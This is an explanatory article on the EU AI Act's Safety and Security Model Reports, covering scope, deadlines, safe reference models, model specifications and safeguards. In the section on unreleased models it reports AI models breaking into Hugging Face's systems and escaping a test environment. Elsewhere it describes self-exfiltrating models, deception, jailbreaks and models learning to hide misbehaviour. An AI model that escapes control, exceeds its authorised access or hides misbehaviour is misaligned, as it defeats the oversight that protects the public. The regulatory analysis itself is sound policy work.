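# Safety and Security Model Reports to the EU AI Office

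## What the Model Report is and who files it

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document that an AI company writes about one of its most capable models and gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models under the EU's AI Act. In it, the company describes the model, sets out the large-scale risks the model could pose and the tests it ran to measure them, lists its safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is low enough for release. Outside testers may contribute findings and the AI Office may ask for more material, but the company, not the AI Office, decides whether the risk is acceptable.

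The duty to write a Model Report comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter ("signatories") promise in Commitment 7 to create a Model Report before placing a model on the market, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A company has to write a report only if it has signed the chapter and its model belongs to the AI Act's top category.

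### Which models fall under the duty

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Under the working test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some models that meet this test may still fall outside the definition, and some that don't may fall within it.

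Most general-purpose models don't need a Model Report, because the duty covers only models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

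This kind of definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, and the Act also sets a numerical threshold. It presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and if the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

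The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It may be based anywhere in the world. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Act grants some exemptions for free and open-source models, but these no longer apply once a model is classified as having systemic risk.

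"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Commission counts access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. It also counts purely internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Article 55 and the legal status of the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. And they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

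None of the four duties in Article 55(1) requires a Model Report. The only things providers must report to the AI Office unprompted under Article 55 are serious incidents, after they happen. A provider could in principle assess its model's risks thoroughly, keep the results to itself and still satisfy the wording of the second duty. The Code fills that gap for companies that sign it. The legal bases for Commitment 7, according to Samwald and colleagues, are Article 55(1) and Article 56(5), which covers the reports that participants in a code make to the AI Office.

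The Code has limited legal force, which some accounts overstate. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities must start from the assumption that it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act reserves this presumption for standards, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes it to the Code as well and calls it a strong incentive to sign. The Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

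On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission states that it and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other companies will have, which has some value for a company with a release date. But a signatory could file a complete Model Report on time and the Commission could still find that the company failed to mitigate a risk described in the report.

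### How the drafters arrived at a reporting duty

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the Safety and Security chapter.

The experts worked through several public drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the first draft's objectives and refined and expanded its commitments. The most important change for the Model Report came in March 2025 with the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, it was undecided whether the Code would contain key performance indicators, fixed measures on which every company would have to show results. The third draft contained none. It "sharpened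 the reporting Commitments" instead, and stated that indicators were not expected in the final version either.

This choice probably explains a good deal about the final document. Without common indicators, which would have let it compare companies on a single scale, the AI Office depends on each company's account of its own model, written by the company's own criteria. The quality of that account therefore matters much more.

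The March draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk and two more for all providers of general-purpose models. The final Safety and Security chapter has ten. The Code was due in May 2025, according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published it on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

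### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Companies have some freedom in deciding which risks a given model poses. They compile a list of candidates from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and work out which of these are systemic. Four risks, however, are compulsory. Samwald and colleagues call them the specified systemic risks, and a signatory must identify and analyse each of them for every model with systemic risk:

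- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the damage they can do.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The drafters list misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and the autonomous creation of other AI models among the possible origins.
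- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, for example, or the writing of code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could enable somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

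Three of these risks mainly concern what people might do with a model. A company cannot rule out loss of control by vetting its customers, because that risk concerns what the model itself might do. The list is a minimum, so a signatory that finds another systemic risk in its model, such as a risk to democratic processes or public mental health, must put it through the same assessment.

### The Framework and the Model Report

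Signatories also produce a Safety and Security Framework, which is easy to confuse with the Model Report. The Framework covers the whole company and describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk in general, including when in development it runs quick tests, who is responsible for which risk, and what criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The main criteria are risk tiers, measurable levels of risk that the company defines by what a model can do. For each tier, the Framework outlines the safeguards that a model at that level would need. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

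The Model Report applies these rules to a particular model. Suppose a company's Framework defines a cyber tier for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and names the protections that go with it. The Model Report for a new model then gives the results of the cyber tests, states whether the model has reached the tier, describes the protections in place and argues that they suffice. A reader who has only the Model Report cannot easily tell whether the company set a sensible threshold for the tier, because the justification is in the Framework.

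The two documents also follow different schedules. A signatory must have its Framework approved internally no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before that model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. After release, it reviews the Framework at least every 12 months to check whether the rules are still adequate and whether it has followed them. The Model Report is tied to an individual model and is due by the time that model is released.

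Normally each model gets its own report. Samwald and colleagues allow a single report for several models if the risk work on one can't be understood without reference to the others. "Model" here generally covers the most advanced versions, the versions that many people use, and the versions with few or no safeguards that companies keep for testing. A company does not write a separate report for each version, but it has to cover the differences between them.

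### Who has signed

In early September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include most of the large Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Commitment 7 binds 22 companies in total. xAI must show that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations in some other way.

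Not every signatory on the list files Model Reports. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, and a signatory without such a model has nothing to report. The list also changes. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group of signatories at about 26. A version of the European Commission list from April 2026 still began with Accexible, a company that no longer appears on it.

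Meta is the most prominent Western company that has not signed. Euronews reported that Meta had announced it would not sign before the first signatures became public, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same four duties under *Article 55* as a signatory. Until a harmonised standard exists, it must also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission adds that the company must argue why those means are adequate. The company need not call its submission a Model Report or follow the Code's table of contents, though it may find that writing something very similar is the easiest way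 to persuade the Commission.

### When the rules apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission promised that if signatories did not fully carry out all their commitments at once, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and help them towards full compliance. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, with fines if necessary. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

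An amendment to the AI Act widely known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote several entries in the Act's timetable and left the entry for these models unchanged. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also says these dates are unchanged, and expressly includes the systemic-risk duties for the largest models.

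The Omnibus affected the Code in one respect, by rewording Article 56(6). Under the new wording, the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment of whether they are adequate. It must also monitor, with the Board, whether participants achieve the codes' objectives.

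## When the first report is due and when less is required

A signatory must give the AI Office access to a Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If a company releases a model in the United States in January and in Europe in March, the report is due in March. A preview for a few European customers probably counts as the EU launch if they use the model through an API, because the Commission treats API access as placing on the market.

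Before the report is due, the company has to notify the Commission, settle its Framework and complete its risk assessment.

### From notification to launch

A company first notifies the Commission, under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, that a model has met or will meet the computing threshold. Companies plan the computing power for large training runs in advance, so the two-week notification period can start long before launch, sometimes before training has begun.

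The company must also confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification or two weeks before launch, whichever is earlier. Samwald and colleagues use "confirmed" to mean only that the Framework has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The AI Office does not approve the Framework, but it receives a copy within five business days of confirmation. A company with a Framework from an earlier model has presumably met the confirmation deadline already, unless the new model differs so much that the old Framework no longer fits.

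Throughout development the company also runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses in its Framework, such as a given amount of training compute. These tests cannot replace the full risk assessment, which the company must complete at least once before launch. In the full assessment it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the full assessment. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

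Nobody can know beforehand how many rounds this will take, so a company that announces a launch date early may miss it. The Code gives some idea of the minimum time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, from designing the tests to analysing the results. A company that still has to find outside testers might first hold a public call, and their example of an adequate call is also open for 20 business days. Done one after the other, the two take eight weeks. A company aiming to launch on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to open its call on 4 January and start testing on 1 February, with no time left to fix any problems found in testing.

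The Model Report is due last. The company can deliver it on launch day, or later if it uses an extension, and does not need an answer from the AI Office before launching. The AI Office should have the Framework about a week before launch at the latest, but it may not learn how the company applied the Framework's rules until the Model Report arrives.

### The 15-business-day delay

A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim Model Report "without delay". For a new model, "without delay" most naturally means on launch day.

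The Code contains no procedure for the good-faith condition. A signatory does not have to apply for the extra days, and the Code sets neither criteria for good faith nor a deadline for the AI Office to object. A cautious company would ask the AI Office before taking the extension, because otherwise the AI Office could later treat its report as overdue.

The interim report consists of two parts of the full report. The first is the written case that the risk is acceptable and an account of how the company decided to go ahead. The second covers changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes capable models much more efficient, or signs that models' reasoning has become harder for people to read. The company can submit the rest later, including the descriptions of the model and its safeguards, the test results and any reports from outside testers.

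For up to three weeks, the AI Office may have the company's argument without the evidence behind it. The argument must be detailed, so it will probably include some test results, but the company chooses which ones. An official who doubts a cyber score on 2 March cannot look up how the company ran the test or read samples of the model's output, even though customers are already using the model.

The three-week extension applies only to delivering the report. The company must still complete the full risk assessment before launch, so it cannot use the extra time to run tests it skipped. Commitment 7 also still requires it to create the report before placing the model on the market. Read literally, this means the company may hold a finished report before sending it to the AI Office, but the drafters more likely wanted to leave time for final edits and legal review.

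Suppose a company launches on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the whole extension:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | The company notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the threshold |
| 15 February | The company confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | The AI Office has the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
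| 1 March | The company launches the model, having finished the full risk assessment, and delivers the interim report | Assessment before launch, interim report without delay |
| 22 March | The company delivers the full Model Report | 15 business days after launch |

The two Framework deadlines fall on the same day here only because the company notified the Commission on 18 January. If it had notified the Commission on 1 December 2026, the Framework would have been due on 29 December. Public holidays could shift some of the dates, and the Code does not define whose holidays count.

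This timetable does not fit a model that was already on the market when the rules began to apply, because its launch date has passed. The Code sets no other date for such a model, so the sensible deadline for its first report is 2 August 2027, when the Act's transition period ends.

### One report for several models, and less detail for small firms

A company may cover several models in one report only if the risk work on them is inseparable. This could apply to a large model and a smaller one trained on its outputs, if both went through the same tests and sit behind the same filters. Sharing a launch date would not be enough. A combined report does not seem to postpone the deadline for any model it covers. If the large model launches in March and the small one in May, the report has to cover the large one in March, and the company has until May to add the small one.

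A company may also refer to information it has already given the AI Office in other reports or notifications, instead of repeating it. This probably saves the most work on security, where many protections cover the whole company and change little from one model to the next. But the reader may have to open several documents with different dates to understand one model.

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps may reduce the level of detail in their reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the SME definition. The European Union explains in a recital to the 2026 amendment of the AI Act that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs and therefore need proportionate rules.

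A small firm must still submit a full report by the same date, but it may write less under each heading to the extent that it lacks the staff or money to write more. The Code's recitals recognise that small firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments altogether, but Commitment 7 contains no such exemption. Small firms can also ask the AI Office for support with external testing and with monitoring after release. Few companies will need these provisions, because a small firm can rarely pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

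### Similarly safe or safer models

A company can avoid several duties if its model adds no material risk over another model that already counts as safe, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The company compares individual model versions separately for each systemic risk, so a new model may qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

The company must first show that the reference is suitable. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with its Model Report received by the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference's design, abilities and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows enough about any model it built itself. For another developer's model, they assume this only if the company has everything it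 would need to do the full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The reference model needs its own report because the company uses the finding on that model to support its finding on the new one. Without that report, the AI Office could not check what the new model was being compared with, and a company could justify one undocumented model by pointing to another. The drafters could not require this for older models, because nobody had to write a Model Report when they came out. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as a reference if nothing is known against it, even though it may have had little testing. This gap is probably small in practice, because models have improved so much since then that many new ones, even cheap ones, will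 score too high to qualify against such an old reference.

With a suitable reference in place, the new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- After identifying the model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to occur that differs materially from those it considered for the reference.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
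- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

If the company is unsure, because its measurements may be inaccurate or it lacks information about the reference, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

A company that sells a large model and has filed a report on it might then build a smaller, cheaper model that scores lower on every cyber benchmark. If the company offers the smaller model through the same interface and behind the same filters, the model will probably qualify for the reduced requirements on cyber offence. If the company publishes the parameters for download instead, users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. That is a materially different scenario, so the model may well not qualify, even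 though it is less capable.

A new flagship that clearly beats its predecessor will nearly always fail the benchmark condition, so the reduced requirements mainly benefit smaller and cheaper models. But the allowance for minor gains creates a loophole. Once a company has completed a model's own assessment and given the AI Office its report, it can use that model as the reference for the next one. Each model could be slightly more capable than the last, and Appendix 2 of the Code does not require the company to compare the newest with the oldest. The ban on material increases and the safety margin slow this drift, but both apply to one comparison at a time.

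If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the company does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk before launch, or give them access to the model after release to help monitor it. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. The company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a qualifying model, or a summary of its Framework if all its models qualify. The rule on summaries does not specify whether a model must qualify for every risk or just one. The stricter reading makes more sense, because a summary describes all the model's risks.

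The company still has to do its own risk assessment and file a Model Report on time. In the report, it must explain how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions for the relief. The AI Office can then check the claim, but often only after the model is on sale.

A reference model can lose its status, for example when a serious incident gives reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on the old one. If it can't, it must treat those models like any others and do everything it skipped, including the external testing. If the reference lost its status on 1 March 2027, the company would have until 1 September.

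Six months is more than enough time, since a public call for testers followed by a round of tests can take eight weeks. Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the dependent models in the meantime. But signatories also promise to offer a model only while its risks are acceptable, and an incident that discredits the reference may raise the same doubts about every model the company has compared with it. The company might then have to restrict those models, or revise their reports, well before the six months end.

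### Models that never reach the market

The filing date depends on a launch, but a company may use its most capable model only internally, for research or to help build the next model, and never sell access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Lawyers and officials have since disagreed about whether, and how far, the AI Act covers such a model.

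On a narrow reading of the Code, a company that never releases its model never has to submit a first report, because Commitment 7 ties that report to market placement and sets no other date for it.

The structure of the AI Act supports this reading. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. The Act's definition of a provider depends on market placement, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-release research models. On a strict view, a company that is still testing a model is not yet the provider of that model, even if it already sells others. The AI Office's strongest powers are to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers also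 mean little for a model that no customer has.

An escape from a test does not obviously change this, because the company did not supply the model to anyone. Gori draws a parallel with the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on defective products, which allows a manufacturer to defend itself by claiming that it lost control of the product unwillingly. Soares reports that Gori is unsure whether it should be enough for an AI company to argue that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it.

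Those who think the Act applies before a model's release can point to two of its rules. The notification can be due while the model is still in training, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Both rules would be hard to explain if the Act applied only after release.

The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" to include some internal use. A model that screens every request customers send to a public chatbot might well qualify as essential to a service for third parties, even though no outsider uses it directly. The case is weaker for a model that writes code for the company's researchers. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because they keep it in-house. She considers internal use especially important for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves without human help, since developers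 often use AI internally for that kind of work.

The Code also supports the broad reading. Signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before launch, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. They must protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. These passages are good evidence of what signatories have agreed to, but weaker evidence of what the law requires of everyone, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

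The European Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, including loss of control, apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission also appears to hold that serious incidents during testing must be reported. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required under the Act after models escaped a test in May. That example would be stronger evidence if it were clear that none of the models involved had already been released.

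The Commission's position is fairly convincing for a model that the company intends to release, because the company cannot reasonably wait until launch day to start assessing risks that arise during training. It is less convincing for a model that the company means to keep in-house from the start, because no launch ever makes the company its provider. Even if the Commission is right about both, its statement concerns the duties to assess and mitigate risk, so a signatory that assessed its internal model thoroughly would still have no deadline for sending the AI Office a Model Report.

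Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and a lead negotiator on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. But when he listed those powers for Soares, he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what the Commission can do about models that have not been placed there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested examining whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code. This would avoid part of the problem for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, since several of those promises expressly cover development. It would be less useful against a developer that has not signed.

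The Commission at first dealt informally with the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials were in contact with both companies and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. In September, Gori told Soares that experts had not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. By 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies, though it was still unsettled whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

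## What the report says about the model and its safeguards

The test results in a full Model Report make little sense until an official knows what the model is, who uses it and what protects it. The Code sets out this descriptive content in Measures 7.1 and 7.5 and the later points of Measure 7.3.

### The model and its training

The company gives a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances come mostly from the model's surroundings, including the tools and computing power it can use and how closely people supervise it. Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other factors as possible sources of systemic risk,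 and the lists are open-ended.

An official can compare the description with these lists to look for gaps in the company's risk analysis. If a company describes a model that can operate a computer and direct other AI models, its analysis of loss of control should cover both abilities.

The company also describes the training method and data, and how the model differs from the company's other models on the market. These differences are probably the most useful part for an official who knows the previous model, because they show which earlier findings may no longer hold. For example, a new training method can change a model's tendencies even if the architecture stays the same.

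An accurate description of a model's training can still be too general to satisfy Measure 7.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document that accompanied the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, briefly describes how Astra was trained. OpenAI used diverse datasets, filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to reason before it answers. The same is true of OpenAI's other reasoning models. A Model Report that included only this description of training would fall short of the measure, because an official could not learn from it how Astra's training differed from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

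### Uses and versions

The company must describe how people have used the model so far and how it expects them to use it. Before a launch, past use is mostly use inside the company. The Code specifically includes use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models, because a flaw in one model can then affect the evidence about another. Suppose a company uses model A to grade the safety tests of model B. If A is later found to miss some kinds of deception, an official who knows that A graded B's tests will also doubt B's results.

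The model's expected uses help officials judge whether the company ran the right tests. If the company expects customers to let the model work alone for hours with internet access, tests in which the model only answers questions are a poor guide to the risk.

These expectations can quickly become outdated. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If OpenAI was already planning these agents at launch, they were an expected use. Information from actual use can later correct such forecasts. In July 2026, the AI Office and the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed how to use this information for risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

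The company describes how the risks and safeguards differ between all versions of the model that are in use, on the market or about to go on the market. For example, a company might sell a general version to the public and another, which refuses fewer requests, to vetted security researchers. Officials need to know which version the company tested, because a reassuring result for the public version may not apply to the researchers' version.

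"In use" also brings in versions that never leave the company, though only if it sells the model in some other version.

### The model specification

Measure 7.1 also requires a model specification, a statement of how the company intends the model to behave. It must contain the principles the model should follow, the order of priority among principles and instructions, the topics on which the model should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's first message). Links are enough if the company has already published them.

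The specification gives the AI Office a baseline for judging the model's behaviour. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users, contrary to OpenAI's stated intentions. If those intentions had not been written down, an outsider who noticed the flattery could not have known whether it was a fault or a product decision.

The Code does not state how detailed the specification must be. The most developed answer is in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI that has no official status. Chan argues that the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the model's risks, so the company must include any detail that could significantly affect those risks and may leave out the rest.

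A ban on helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons, for example, doesn't settle whether the model may give general facts about them. Such facts could help an attacker, but they are also useful for education and defence. On Chan's reading, the company has to state how much of this information the model may give, which may take only a few words.

Chan applies the same test to the order of priority among principles. OpenAI's public Model Spec contains more than 30 principles, and even 30 form 435 pairs, any of which might conflict. He would require companies to address only the conflicts that matter for systemic risk, such as those between honesty and withholding dangerous information, or between a user's instructions and instructions hidden in a web page the model reads. A company can settle many of these conflicts at once with a general ranking of whose instructions count most,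 as OpenAI does.

The Code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but one model may run with several. Chan concludes that a company must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, but not those its customers write. xAI's Grok 4, for example, had an instruction about handling political questions in its chat prompt but not in its prompt for developers, and that instruction could reduce the risk of manipulation. Chan's reading seems right, since a company already has to explain how safeguards differ between versions. Even if it is wrong, the AI Office can probably obtain the prompts by asking for the company's documentation on how it builds the model into its products.

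Chan also suggests that an official could find omissions in a specification by comparing it with the company's advertising, its Framework and its choice of tests. An earlier version of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, for example, had no principles on autonomy, although autonomy bears directly on loss of control. A company that advertises a model's ability to work alone presumably has intentions about how it should do so.

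System prompts are harder to check because a company can change them at any time. Chan insists that the submitted prompts must match those in use, and suggests comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, though the extracted versions should be treated with caution. The AI Office could also ask how the company prevents unauthorised changes. But a minor edit to a prompt does not by itself require the company to revise its Model Report, so the AI Office's copy will often be slightly out of date.

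### Safety mitigations

The Code requires a description of "all safety mitigations implemented", which limit harmful behaviour and misuse. These usually include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. A full list lets officials see what would still protect the public if one measure failed.

The company must then explain why these measures suffice, including against people who try to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues mention jailbreaking (getting past a model's refusals with cleverly written requests) and fine-tuning attacks (training the model further to remove its restraints). The explanation must also fit how the company releases the model, since a downloaded model runs without the filters on the company's servers.

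The Code requires measures to be "sufficiently robust" without giving a figure, and a single refusal rate can mislead. If a model blocks 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, it will withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI therefore gave simulated attackers a fixed number of attempts and counted the defence as successful only if it withstood all of them. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product. To interpret the score, an official would need to know how many attempts the defence had to withstand and that the filters were absent.

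The company must also state the limitations of its safeguards. For instance, Samwald and colleagues note that training on examples of undesirable behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The model may keep the behaviour but learn to avoid its recognisable signs. When OpenAI revised Astra's system card on 9 September, it similarly acknowledged that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

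The list of limitations is probably the most valuable part of the safeguards section, and the part a company has most reason to keep short. An official can check whether the list is candid by comparing it with the company's own test results. If the tests include successful attacks that the list leaves out, the company should explain the omission.

### The Security Goal and the defences against theft

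Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The company first describes its Security Goal, which names the attackers that the defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least two groups:

- Outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code defines them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
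- Insiders. These include disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Accidental leaks also count.

The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", based on what the company's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. The Code does not explicitly mention hostile states, but a company would need a good reason to leave them out for a model with strong cyber abilities, because a foreign intelligence service might want to steal it.

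An official cannot judge a defence without knowing which attackers it is meant to stop. Encryption, for example, helps against an outside thief but does much less against an employee who is authorised to use the key. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of the model's full activity within the company, but it does not name the attackers OpenAI had in mind.

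The Model Report must describe all the security measures and explain how they achieve the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other relevant guidance. The Code's own list, in Appendix 4, covers general network security, the protection of stored and running models, the software that can reach them, insider threats, and checks that the defences work. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure. A company may replace the measure if its organisation or infrastructure requires a different one, but it must still achieve the objective and justify the replacement in the report.

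These justifications save the AI Office time because it can concentrate on the exceptions. However, they will not reveal every difference between companies. The list qualifies several measures with "as appropriate", so a company that considers one of them inappropriate may not regard omitting it as a departure.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, and it ends when the company publishes its own model's parameters. In either case, the security section could presumably be very short, as long as the company shows that the exemption applies.

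### Plans for the next six months

The company describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and which new safeguards it plans for them.

With this information, the AI Office can ask whether the safeguards are keeping pace with the models. If a company expects its next model to be much better at working without supervision but plans no change to its monitoring, an official can raise this before the launch. The AI Office can also compare these plans with the Framework, in which the company estimates when it will reach the next risk tier. If the company expects a large increase in ability this winter but doesn't expect to reach the next tier for two years, at least one of the two documents probably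 needs correcting.

The plans do not bind the company. Signatories recognise in the Code's recitals that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. This is sensible, because a company that feared being held to its forecasts would write vaguer ones, but it makes an honest change of plan hard to tell from an omission. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the system card nineteen days after Astra's launch. A company almost certainly knows about models it will release within three weeks, so a six-month outlook that left them out would be incomplete.

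### Changes in the wider risk picture

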